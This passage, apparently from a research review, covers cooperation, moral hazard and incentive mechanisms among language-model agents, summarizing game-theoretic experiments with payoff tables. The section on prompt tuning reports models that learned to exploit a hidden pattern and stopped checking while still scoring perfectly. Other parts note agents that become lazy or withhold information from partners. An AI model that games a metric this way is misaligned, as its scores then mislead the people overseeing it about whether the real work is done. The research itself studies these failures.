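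A shared network probably helps too. If the random helpers in the earlier example all run on one network, each attempt provides evidence from every agent at once. The group then needs fewer than eight attempts at any size, whereas 101 agents with separate networks need 400. This calculation assumes that the agents are interchangeable, as they are in s³. Interchangeability may also make laziness less likely in s³, because a habit of doing nothing would spread to every copy and the team would fail. ReMA's planner and solver also share a network, but their prompts give them different roles, so the model could learn to be lazy just in the solver role.

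Individual credit is therefore not necessary for training a useful team, at least when the agents share a network and the designers can run many attempts. It may still make training more effective or more efficient. Neither Avalon-M1 nor s³ tests against individual credit. In the one direct comparison here, from Dr. MAMR, training with individual credit scored 7 points higher on OlympiadBench, but that was for a two-agent team with fixed roles, where laziness had already appeared.

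### When the team reward is gone

Training agents on a team reward does not guarantee that they will cooperate in games where each agent has its own payoff. Zarov and colleagues had copies of Avalon-M1 play several such games at different points in training. In a public goods game, the copies contributed about half of their tokens at step 50, 81 percent at step 100, 31 percent at step 150 and about half at the end. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout.

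Eight agents played a stag hunt that succeeded only if at least six of them joined. Over training, the share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff for not joining, but the reasoning didn't become more openly self-interested. They seem to have become more worried that the others wouldn't join, and training with a team reward had not taught them to solve that problem.

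## When does it pay an agent to check, inform or warn others?

An agent that checks a colleague's plan or warns of a risk spends time, tokens or money, and most of the benefit goes to whoever acts on the result. The others often can't see whether it checked at all, so it may check too little. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyzed the problem for groups that share what they produce. Suppose each of four agents can check its part of a project at a cost of 1, and each check adds 3 to the project's value, which the agents split equally. In this public goods game, an agent gets back only 0.75 from a check that costs it 1, so none of them checks. An effort is worthwhile for the group when its total benefit exceeds its cost, but for the agent making it only when that agent's share of the benefit does. A team reward would also split the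 cost of each check, but here each agent bears the cost of its own checks.

Dividing the value differently can't motivate all four agents, because each needs at least a third of what its check adds and four thirds is more than the whole. As Border states in *Moral hazard in teams*, this assumes that payments can depend only on the team's total output and must add up to that output. If agents can vary their effort smoothly, the problem arises with even two of them. The best effort for the group is the point where a little more would cost exactly what it adds. An agent will choose that level only if it receives everything its extra effort adds, and payments that add up to the output can't give both agents that much.

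Holmstrom proposes an outsider who doesn't have to pay out the full value. In the example, the outsider could pay the agents 12 if all four check and nothing otherwise. An agent that skips its check would then save 1 but lose 3. The agents would find it hard to enforce this rule themselves, because after one missed check they would still have 9 to share and no reason to throw it away. As in other all-or-nothing games, nobody checking is also an equilibrium. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that such contracts do not generally produce the best effort when agents dislike risk.

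### A game about warnings

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies this problem with a text game called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. In the basic version, two agents are each responsible for a case with four options. Both agents can see what every option is worth, but one option in each case is unsafe, and each agent can find the unsafe option only in the other's case. In the paper's worked example, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2. The 13 option is unsafe, so the right choice is the 8.

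The game has four stages:

1. The agents see the options and their values.
2. Each agent either answers an easy question about its own case, such as which option has the lowest value, and earns 0.35, or pays a fee of 0.10 to learn which option in the other agent's case is unsafe.
3. An agent that paid for a check can post an anonymous warning on a shared board.
4. Each agent reads the board and chooses an option in its own case. The right choice earns 0.15, and each agent earns another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

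Checking therefore costs 0.45 in total, the fee plus the 0.35 that the agent could have earned. If agents pass on and follow warnings correctly, and an agent without a warning picks the unsafe option, the payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

| | Partner checks | Partner answers |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This game is an unusually risky stag hunt. An agent that checks alone loses 0.45 and raises its partner's payoff by only 0.15, because the team reward requires both agents to choose correctly. Checking raises an agent's expected payoff only if it thinks its partner is more than 90 percent likely (0.45/0.50) to check too.

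A fee between 0.15 and 0.30 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.30, both agents are better off if both answer.

### How large a share makes checking pay

To remove the uncertainty about the partner, Malenfant replaced it with a script that always checks, posts the right warning and follows any warning it receives. The language model then has one decision to make. Malenfant also varied how the two agents divide the team reward, which totals 1.00. If the model's share is α and the fee is k, its payoffs are

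check: 0.15 + α − k

answer: 0.15 + 0.35

The 0.15 appears in both lines because the model's final choice depends on the partner's warning. Checking therefore gives a higher payoff when α is above 0.35 + k.

At a fee of 0.10, the threshold share is 0.45, so a model with an equal share of 0.5 does better by checking. It gets 0.55 if it checks and 0.50 if it answers without checking. At a fee of 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.60, and the same model gets 0.40 if it checks and 0.50 if it answers. But the check is worth 0.65 to the partner, which gets half of the team reward and 0.15 for its own right choice. A model that maximizes its own payoff would therefore skip the check, gaining 0.10 and leaving the group 0.55 worse off. It would check if it valued the partner's payoff a sixth as much as its own.

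### Which models followed their own payoff

Malenfant tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Muse Spark 1.1. Each made 3,015 decisions, 45 for each of 67 combinations of share and fee, with nine fees from 0 to 0.40. They checked this often, in percent:

| Model | All cases where checking loses payoff | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
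|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 68.9 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3 | 14.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 |
| Fable 5 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

For Sol, Nemotron and Opus, the share at which the model began to check most of the time was close to the predicted threshold at every fee, with average errors of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030. For Opus, though, the error describes only its behavior near the threshold. When Opus received no share of the team reward, it lost at least 0.35 by checking but still checked about two thirds of the time, far more often than when it stood to lose 0.05. A fixed weight on the partner's payoff can't explain this, because Opus would then check most often when it lost the least by checking.

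The models that checked at a loss understood the payoffs. Each model answered 1,005 comprehension questions, on which Nemotron scored 99.7 percent and the other four scored 100 percent. In the short reasons the models wrote for each decision, Fable typically acknowledged that answering would pay 0.05 more but declined to trade its partner's safety for it. Sol and Nemotron compared the two payoffs and took the larger.

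The prompt gave the models their own payoff as the objective, so Sol and Nemotron followed the instruction and Fable overrode it. The table therefore doesn't rank the models from selfish to generous. The word "unsafe" may also have mattered more than the partner's payoff, because developers train models to avoid harm. The models might make fewer sacrifices in a version where the bad option was merely worth less.

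The test was also easier than real work in two ways. The prompt displayed both payoffs, such as 0.5000 and 0.4500, so a model could find the higher one by comparing two numbers. An agent reviewing a colleague's code would have to estimate how much effort a review takes and how likely it is to find anything. The scripted partner also always acted on warnings.

### When the partner can fail too

Fable behaved very differently in the full game, where two copies of a model play each other through all four stages. It checked only 26.7 percent of the time at a fee of 0.10, 5.6 percent at 0.15, and never at 0.40. The pair never achieved team success at any fee. At a fee of 0.10, Fable correctly answered its own question in 71.1 percent of cases, which is nearly all the cases where it didn't check, so formatting errors don't explain the low rate of checking.

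The full game differed from the scripted test in several ways. In the scripted test, Fable knew that answering would lead to an unsafe choice and that checking would prevent it. In the full game, a check helps only if the agent writes a usable warning and the partner follows it, and the checker gets the team reward only if the partner has checked too. Because its partner rarely checked, answering was also better for Fable's own payoff. Malenfant's results don't identify which difference mattered most, but they show that a model's willingness to sacrifice payoff in a fully spelled-out dilemma is a poor predictor of whether it will check when it must work out the value of checking itself.

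Sol moved in the opposite direction. It never checked at a loss in the scripted test, but in the full game it checked 78 percent of the time at a fee of 0.20 and 80 percent at 0.25. At those fees, an agent does better by answering than by checking, regardless of what its partner does. Sol mostly stopped checking only at 0.40, where checking no longer benefits an agent even if both agents do it. An agent choosing for the pair would behave this way. The instructions may explain this, because the rules of the full game seem to include helping the group avoid unsafe choices.

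Larger groups make checking riskier. Malenfant arranged up to ten agents in a ring, where each can check the next agent's case and the team reward depends on all of them choosing correctly. With ten agents and a fee of 0.10, checking is worth the fee only if an agent expects each of the other nine to check with at least 98.8 percent probability. Opus checked 90 percent of the time in pairs and 14.7 percent in groups of ten. Sol still checked 96 percent of the time in groups of ten, but team success fell to 68.9 percent, about what to expect when ten agents each succeed 96 percent of the time and a single failure spoils the result. Malenfant ran the scripted test only with pairs, so there is no similar measurement of how models respond to their own share in a larger group.

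Signing the warnings made no reliable difference. Malenfant compared anonymous and signed notes across thirteen open-weight models, and team success averaged 2.6 points lower with signed notes, which could be chance. Nobody's payoff depended on who had posted a warning, so a signature gave agents no extra reason to check. Reputation can matter more when agents meet again.

An agent may fail to warn others even when warning them would not lower its own payoff. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), eight language models worked on tasks that required information held by other agents. They were told to maximize the group's success and could send information on request without lowering their own payoff, but some of them withheld it. Sharing required no minimum share of the reward to be worthwhile in that setup, so a larger share would not obviously have helped.

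### Why team success is not enough

A group can check often and still fail. Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, checked 77.8 percent of the time in Malenfant's game, but its teams never succeeded. Only 9.2 percent of its agents received a correct warning and then made the right choice. Malenfant therefore separately measures whether an agent checks, whether it posts the right warning, whether the recipient chooses correctly, and whether the team succeeds.

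The rate of checking can fall because agents stop giving valid replies, not just because the fee rises. As the fee rose from 0 to 0.40, Muse's rate of checking fell from 76.7 to 3.3 percent. The share of agents that gave valid replies throughout also fell, from 72.2 to 3.3 percent, and Muse never earned the 0.35 for answering its own question. Muse was failing to take either action properly more than it was switching to the more profitable one.

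Malenfant found the opposite case, success without checking, after tuning the models' prompts with GEPA, in which a model reviews its own attempts and scores, then rewrites its instructions. Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while its checking rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent.

Muse had found that the most valuable option was unsafe in every case, a pattern Malenfant had created deliberately without telling the models. Three separate rounds of tuning produced the same rule, which was to assume that the top option is unsafe and choose the next one down. An agent that follows this rule can also answer its own question, so it earns 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00, compared with 0.55 for an agent in a pair that checks. While the pattern held, removing checks from the prompts was the right choice, because the pattern already provided the information that an agent would have got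 by checking.

Malenfant then kept the tuned prompts fixed and changed the pattern. When an option's value no longer indicated whether it was unsafe, team success fell to 12.5 percent. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, it fell to zero, because the agents avoided the unsafe option but also kept passing over the most valuable one, which was now the right answer. Muse with its original prompt succeeded in 89.1 percent of cases in the first version and 100 percent in the second, so the new versions were not too hard for it.

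For Opus, tuning produced three prompts that all reached 100 percent. With one, the agent checked every time and still succeeded in every case after the pattern changed. With the other two, it had almost entirely stopped checking, and success fell to 12.5 percent and then to zero, as Muse's had. The original team scores did not show this difference.

### Giving credit for what a check changes

Malenfant responds with a tuning method called CREDIT, which uses four versions of each pair of cases. All four have the same visible text, but the unsafe option in each case is either the most valuable or the second most valuable. No rule based on the visible values can solve all four, so the shortcut stops working during training.

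CREDIT also replays each version with the checker answering its own question instead of checking, to measure how much the check adds to the group's average score. Checking earns credit only if the agent checks in all four versions and the check improves the score in each. Tuning starts with the decision to check, then moves to writing the warning, then to using it, and finally to all three together.

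With CREDIT, Muse and Opus checked every time, passed on every warning correctly and succeeded in every test case, whichever option was unsafe. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B checked 99 percent of the time, but its teams succeeded only 42 to 54 percent of the time because agents often didn't use the warnings well.

The credit calculation probably contributed little to the results for Muse and Opus. If both agents check, the average score is 0.55. If one of them answers its question instead, the score falls to 0.20 when the unwarned partner chooses wrongly, but rises to 0.775 when the partner guesses right, so a lucky guess in one of the four versions is enough to reduce the credit to zero. Opus earned no credit on any of the 32 sets of cases used to select its prompts, and Muse earned some on at most six. The search stopped anyway because its stopping score didn't require any credit.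 For both models, the prompts changed only in the first stage, which rewards the choice with the better worst-case result.

The tuned models also check when there is nothing to gain. When the least valuable option is always the unsafe one, two agents that pick the most valuable option and never check score 1.00 each, while Opus agents using the CREDIT prompts score 0.55. When value and safety are unrelated, only a quarter of Opus's checks improve the score. CREDIT kept these models from relying on a shortcut by making them check every time, which is different from recognizing when a check is worthwhile.

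## Which added rules make cooperation pay, and what can rules not fix?

Training and prompting change how agents respond to a game's payoffs. A designer can instead change the game itself by adding a rule, such as a fine, a reputation record or a contract. Economists call such a rule a mechanism. A mechanism makes cooperation worthwhile only if it cancels what a player gains by defecting.

### Fines and rewards

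In a public goods game, contributing becomes the dominant choice once the fine on each withheld token is above 1 − m, the giver's net loss. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, the fine must be above 0.6 per token, or above 12 for a free rider who withholds all 20. If the authority catches only half of all free riders, that total must be above 24. If it catches one in four, the total must be above 48, which is more than the 44 tokens a free rider holds.

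A reward of more than 0.6 for each contributed token changes the incentive as much as a fine of the same size. The reward costs more because everyone collects it in every round when it works, while nobody has to pay a fine that works. Rewarding four full contributors costs 48 tokens per round, as much as the pool adds to the group's total.

Many groups have no authority to levy fines, so their members have to punish each other. Suppose a player can spend one token to take three away from someone else. Three players have contributed everything and hold 24 tokens each, while a free rider holds 44. The free rider would have had 32 by contributing, so the others have to take away more than 12 tokens to make free riding the worse choice. If they spend five tokens between them, they remove 15 and leave the free rider with 29.

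If the free rider then contributes from the next round on, each of the other three gains 8 tokens a round. A contributor who pays for all five punishment tokens recovers the cost in one round. But the other two contributors gain just as much without paying, so each would rather someone else did the punishing, as in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Punishing is therefore a public good too. Game theorists use the term "second-order free riders" for players who contribute to the pool but don't help punish. In the last round, a player gains nothing by punishing, even if no one else will do it. A self-interested player therefore won't punish, and the threat of punishment won't deter a free rider who knows this.

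### Language models that could choose a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether language models would pay to reward or punish each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups, each with its own pool. In one group, members could afterwards spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each reward token gave the recipient one token, and each punishment token took away three. The prompts stated no goal, and the agents could not talk or recognize each other from one round to the next.

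If all seven agents join the same group, m is only 0.23, and a complete free rider gains 15.4 tokens. Six punishment tokens, one from each of the other agents, are enough to cancel this gain. Rewards only move a token from one agent to another, so cancelling it takes 16 reward tokens.

| Model | Tokens contributed, of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions (%) | Gave 5 tokens or fewer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
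| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. All contributed less than the four conventional models. OpenAI's o1-mini opted out of sanctions most often, in 72 percent of its choices. One of its written justifications was that free riding was the best strategy in a group where nobody could punish it. But opting out and free riding did not always go together. GPT-4o-mini opted out 41 percent of the time and never gave 5 tokens or fewer, while o3-mini at its medium setting always joined the group with sanctions and still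 gave only 11 tokens.

In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues on which this one was based, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every language model gave more rewards than punishments.

The runs date from January to March 2025, so all these models are now old. The evidence that reasoning itself reduces cooperation is also limited, because the study compared different models rather than one model with and without reasoning, and the results for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting each come from a single run.

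### Rules that need no volunteer to punish

If the same players expect to meet again, they can respond to free riding by no longer contributing. This threat has no second-order problem, because once the others stop, stopping is also the best choice for each player. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that everyone contributes until someone free rides and then nobody ever does again. A player who keeps contributing gets 32 a round. One who free rides gets 44 once and 20 from then on. Contributing is at least as good if

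δ ≥ (44 − 32) / (44 − 20) = 0.5

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the same calculation gives (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. With more than two players, the response also hurts those who contributed, since everyone's payoff falls to 20.

Reputation can replace repeated meetings when partners change. Tewolde and colleagues mention that it can spread through gossip and public reviews. Suppose each later partner hears of a defection with probability q, and those who hear of it defect. In the same prisoner's dilemma, a defector gets 4 now, then 1 from each partner who has heard and 4 from each who hasn't. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if q × δ is at least one third, where δ is the chance of another round. If δ is 0.8, the news has to reach at least 42 percent of later partners.

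A simple record of past choices also brings back second-order free riding, in which players leave punishment to others. A player who punishes a known defector by defecting gets a defection on its own record, so it may prefer to cooperate. If the record also shows what the player's earlier partners had done, later partners can tell punishment from free riding.

A mediator is a third party that chooses for any player who asks, following a plan that all the players know. In the four-player game, the mediator could contribute for everyone if all four delegate their choice, and otherwise contribute nothing for those who did. If the other three delegate, a player gets 32 by delegating too and 20 by refusing, so delegating is the better choice. A more lenient mediator that contributed whenever at least three players delegated would fail, because a lone refuser would get 44 and each player would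 want to be that refuser.

Contracts move payoffs between players without adding to the total. The four players could agree that anyone who withholds a token pays more than 0.6 tokens for it, split equally among the other three. A complete free rider would then pay more than 12 tokens, or more than 4 to each of the others. If the payment is 15, the free rider and the three contributors all end with 29. The contract should take effect only if all four sign, since a player who stays outside while the other three commit to contributing gets 44.

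Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms can sustain that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds. With the fuller reputation record, players would also want to carry out the threats that support the equilibrium. But the bad equilibrium remains, because if everyone expects the others to defect and to reject any contract, doing the same is still a best response.

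### How well the rules worked with newer models

*CoopEval*, the study that contains this proof, tested the mechanisms on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played each other in every combination in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and a traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price, and each gains by undercutting the other until both reach the lowest price allowed.

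Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected in nearly every case. Gemini 3 Flash did so in both modes, and comparing two modes of one model is cleaner than comparing different models, as in 2025. However, the prompts told each model to maximize its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had left the goal open, so the instruction may explain part of the change since 2025.

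Tewolde and colleagues put all the payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the models that earn more become more common:

| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | After higher earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
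| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The chance of another round was 0.8, above the threshold in every game, so the theory allows full cooperation in every row but the first. Reputation fell furthest short of this. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, when nobody had a record yet, every model except Gemini free rode or undercut between 50 and 100 percent of the time. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record at all, so a record of cooperation helped a player little. In a follow-up test on the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated more under reputation when the chance of further rounds was lower, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

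For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design and the players then voted on the proposals, and one good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94 percent of contract proposals made cooperation the best choice whatever the other players did, but in the trust game most models achieved this only 50 to 67 percent of the time. Mediators failed mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate to them. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was the dominant choice but still randomized to "stay unpredictable".

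Contracts produced large transfers between models that the average score does not show. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than full cooperation alone would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Contracts were also the only mechanism under which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B could not solve a stag hunt, a game in which trust alone is enough, so simpler rules may suit weaker models better.

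The near-perfect scores in the last column come from replacing some models with others, since no model in the simulation learned anything. Competition drove out the more cooperative GPT-4o when there was no mechanism, but favored models that cooperated reliably when there was one.

### Why the most cooperation can be too much

Mechanisms can use up part of what cooperation produces. In the 2025 experiment with sanctions, Llama-3.3-70B contributed five tokens more per round than GPT-4o but earned slightly less, 46.8 tokens against 48.1. Agents using o3-mini at its high setting averaged 37 tokens, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Their contributions should have brought them to 47.5, so sanctions destroyed about 10.6 tokens per agent per round. Each token spent on punishment removes four from the group, the one spent and the three taken away.

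*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this trade-off for an outside institution that pays for the incentives. Agents in a population play a social dilemma and tend to copy those who earn more. The institution spends θ on each cooperator, which raises that cooperator's payoff by a × θ. If a is 0.8, a fifth of the spending is wasted. Welfare is the agents' total payoff minus the institution's total spending.

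Suppose that, in a population of 100, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so each cooperator adds 1 to the total. At a = 0.8, a fifth of any reward is wasted. A reward of about 1.28 makes the payoff from cooperating equal to that from defecting and wastes 0.26, which leaves a net gain of 0.74 per cooperator. A reward of 3 would leave 0.40, and a reward of 5 would leave nothing. The share of time the population spends cooperating still rises with every increase in the reward, so an institution that aims for the most cooperation will overspend.

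Nguyen and colleagues prove that if agents respond strongly to payoffs, the reward that maximizes welfare is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the advantage of defecting. In a large population playing the public goods game, that amount is (1 − m)/a per token. If nothing is wasted, it equals the fine of 0.6 per token.

Their measure has a weakness, however, because it adds up welfare over the time when the population contains both cooperators and defectors and leaves out the time when everyone cooperates. This explains why, for rewards that waste nothing (a = 1), measured welfare falls once the reward passes a certain size. Such a reward can't lower the total in any given population and only shortens the mixed period. For wasteful rewards, paying no more than necessary makes sense on any measure.

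Punishment does worse than reward on welfare because both the institution's spending and the defector's loss reduce it. The best level of punishment was often zero, and Nguyen and colleagues had to set the benefit of cooperating at 25 times its cost to get a positive one. If reward and punishment are equally efficient and the population is 100, their formula favors reward as long as at least 9 percent of the spending reaches its target. But the welfare measure leaves out the period after everyone cooperates, when the institution would spend nothing on punishment and the most on rewards.

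In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, with an institution that paid cooperators whenever their share of the population fell below a threshold. Among settings that kept at least about 90 percent of agents cooperating, the cheapest reward did not always produce the highest welfare.

### Situations that a rule cannot tell apart

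The rules discussed so far operate with full information about what the players did. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang and colleagues argue that this information is often missing in practice, and that the gap causes a loss of group welfare that only the agents' own motives can remove. They build on the economics of incomplete contracts, which cannot specify the right action for every situation.

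Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock grows by a factor of 2.5 in good months and only 1.5 in bad ones. If the lake is full, the fishers can take 60 tons in a good month but only 33 in a bad one for it to be full again the next month. A contract that can't refer to the growth rate has to set one limit for both. A limit of 33 wastes fish in good months, and a limit of 60 shrinks the stock in bad ones.

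A rule must treat situations alike if it can't distinguish them, even when the best actions differ. If every rule available to the designer leaves some situations where the best actions are not an equilibrium, self-interested agents will fall short of the best result in those situations, so the expected loss is above zero under any rule. Agents who give enough weight λ to group welfare can still choose the best actions, because they count the harm that defecting does to others, but only if they know which situation they are in. A fisher who cares about the whole group but can't predict the growth rate will set the catch no better than the contract does.

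The theorem assumes that in some situation the best actions are never an equilibrium, and it follows almost at once that the best equilibrium is worse than the best result. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often this assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds in two cases. In one, defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, so any fine or bonus is the same for both. In the other, incentives are limited. For example, a free rider in the four-player game gains 12 tokens, so a rule that can't fine anyone more than 10 will fail.

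Agents can sometimes reach the best result even when their actions are hidden. In the earlier example of four agents who check a project, an outsider could motivate all of them by paying only when the total showed that nobody had skipped a check. In a broader objection from 1999, which Huang and colleagues discuss, the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that parties can write a contract in terms of payoffs, without describing the events behind them, if they can foresee their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Other economists doubt that real parties can make such a commitment.

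### What the experiments with contracts found

Huang and colleagues tested five models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B, on prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts with an added choice between high and low effort. Contracts could refer to whether a player cooperated but not to its effort. Some contracts were agreements in plain language with no enforcement. For others, a coding model turned the agreement into a program that could impose fines, transfer points or override a player's choice. The prompts told agents to maximize their own payoff, told them to maximize the group's, or gave neither instruction. The table shows how often, in percent, both players cooperated with high effort, which was the best result for the group:

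| Game and contract | Selfish prompt | No instruction | Prosocial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, none | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100 |
| Stag hunt, not enforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

When contracts were enforced and agents also made a hidden choice of effort, prosocial agents reached the best result more often than selfish ones, by 61 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 66 in the stag hunt. Without the hidden choice, the difference was only 16 points in each game and could be due to chance. This fits the theory, since selfish agents mostly cooperated when their actions were observable and put in less effort when it was hidden.

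These percentages overstate the unavoidable loss, however. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, add effort by the study's formula, and multiply everything by six to avoid fractions. If a contract forces both players to cooperate, this game remains:

| | Partner makes high effort | Partner makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 16, 16 | 13, 18 |
| Low effort | 18, 13 | 12, 12 |

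In both equilibria where neither player randomizes, one player makes a high effort and the other a low one. Their combined payoff is 31, about 3 percent below the maximum of 32, but the experiment counts this result as a failure. The agents' actual payoffs are more informative. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63 percent of what prosocial agents earned without contracts, and in the stag hunt they earned 87 percent. The loss in the prisoner's dilemma was therefore far larger than hidden effort alone made unavoidable.

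The middle column also weakens the claim that agents need an explicit prosocial instruction. With neither instruction, an unenforced agreement was enough for the models to reach the best result in 89 and 94 percent of games, even though the agreement couldn't mention effort. But the paper's example prompt told players to honor their commitment, which may have had much the same effect as a prosocial instruction.

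Telling players that an agreement was enforced also made them more likely to keep it. In a separate test with Grok 4.1 Fast, players of the simple two-choice games broke a fixed agreement 4 percent of the time when the prompt described it as enforced and 27 percent of the time when it didn't.

### When the agents write bad rules

Huang and colleagues also simulated the fishing lake for up to 12 months, with zero to five prosocial agents among the five fishers. Replacing all five selfish agents with prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and made the lake last about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons to the catch. When the growth rate was fixed, the largest sustainable catch over the year was 600 tons.

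Enforced contracts lowered the catch by about 28 tons when the growth rate was fixed. The theorem can't explain this, because the agents could have written the ideal contract when the stock doubled at a fixed rate. That contract allows 10 tons each from a full lake, but the agents often set limits far too low. One group of GPT-4o agents allowed 1.5 tons each until the stock recovered to 75 tons. Agents rarely corrected such limits, renegotiating in only 12 percent of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient.

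### Who protects the prosocial agents?

If all four players in the public goods game are prosocial, everyone is better off than if all are selfish. But one selfish player can free ride on three prosocial ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that even a single selfish agent can cause a collapse.

The people who choose the agents therefore face the original dilemma themselves. In this game, a person earns 12 tokens more by sending a selfish agent than a prosocial one, whatever agents the others send. If people copy the agents that earn the most, the prosocial ones disappear, as GPT-4o did in the *CoopEval* simulation without mechanisms. Rules can prevent this by making free riding unprofitable, at least when it can be observed.

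For the rest, Huang and colleagues suggest that agents inspect each other's code or prompts and admit only prosocial ones. This requires a lot of information. A group that can't verify an agent's effort would have to verify its goals, and prompting a model to be prosocial doesn't prove that it will be.

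## What weight do language-model agents give to others' payoffs?

In the four-player public goods game, a player who understands the rules and expects nothing in return contributes only if it values another player's token more than half as much as its own. But an agent could also contribute because it hopes the others will reciprocate, because it misread the rules, or because the prompt made contributing look like the expected answer. Withholding tokens is just as ambiguous, since an agent that cares about others may still fail to see how contributing now can lead to gains later.

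*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives up credits so that another model earns more. The first model may do this because it cares about the other, because it expects help later, or because it wants a model with similar goals to have more to spend on those goals. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need situations in which each would lead to a different choice.

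### Separating preferences from mistakes

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested three small open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three two-player dilemmas. The first is a public goods game. In the second, a collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. In the third, the players draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Each game has 500 scenarios, which last one to five rounds and differ in the payoffs, the players' starting wealth, the effect on the environment and the partner's behavior. The partner follows a scripted rule, which the model is told in the prompt.

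From the choices, Abels and colleagues estimate what they call the Preference-Behavior Model. Its first part describes what the agent values:

M × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − Q × payoff gap + V × environmental outcome

M, Q and V are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to one. Q is negative for an agent that likes inequality. The share a measures altruism. Ignoring the payoff gap, an agent values the partner's payoff a/(1 − a) times as much as its own. This ratio is the weight w used earlier, so a = 0.5 means equal weight and a = 0 means pure self-interest.

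The other part describes how the agent turns its preferences into choices. It allows for agents that discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, repeat their last action, sometimes choose at random, or don't reliably pick the better option. Abels and colleagues estimate both parts together, so that a planning error is less likely to be mistaken for selfishness.

Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, so the giver loses 0.4, and the partner copies the agent's previous contribution. A selfish agent that plans ahead contributes in every round but the last, because each token brings back 0.8 a round later. A selfish agent that looks only one round ahead never contributes. In the last round, when there is nothing left to gain from the partner, an agent contributes only if its w is above 0.4/0.8, or one half. Returns vary across the scenarios, and this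 last-round threshold ranges from about 0.03 to 0.9 when both players are paid at the same rate and the environment is not at stake, so an agent's choices can narrow down its w.

### Questionnaires gave the wrong answer

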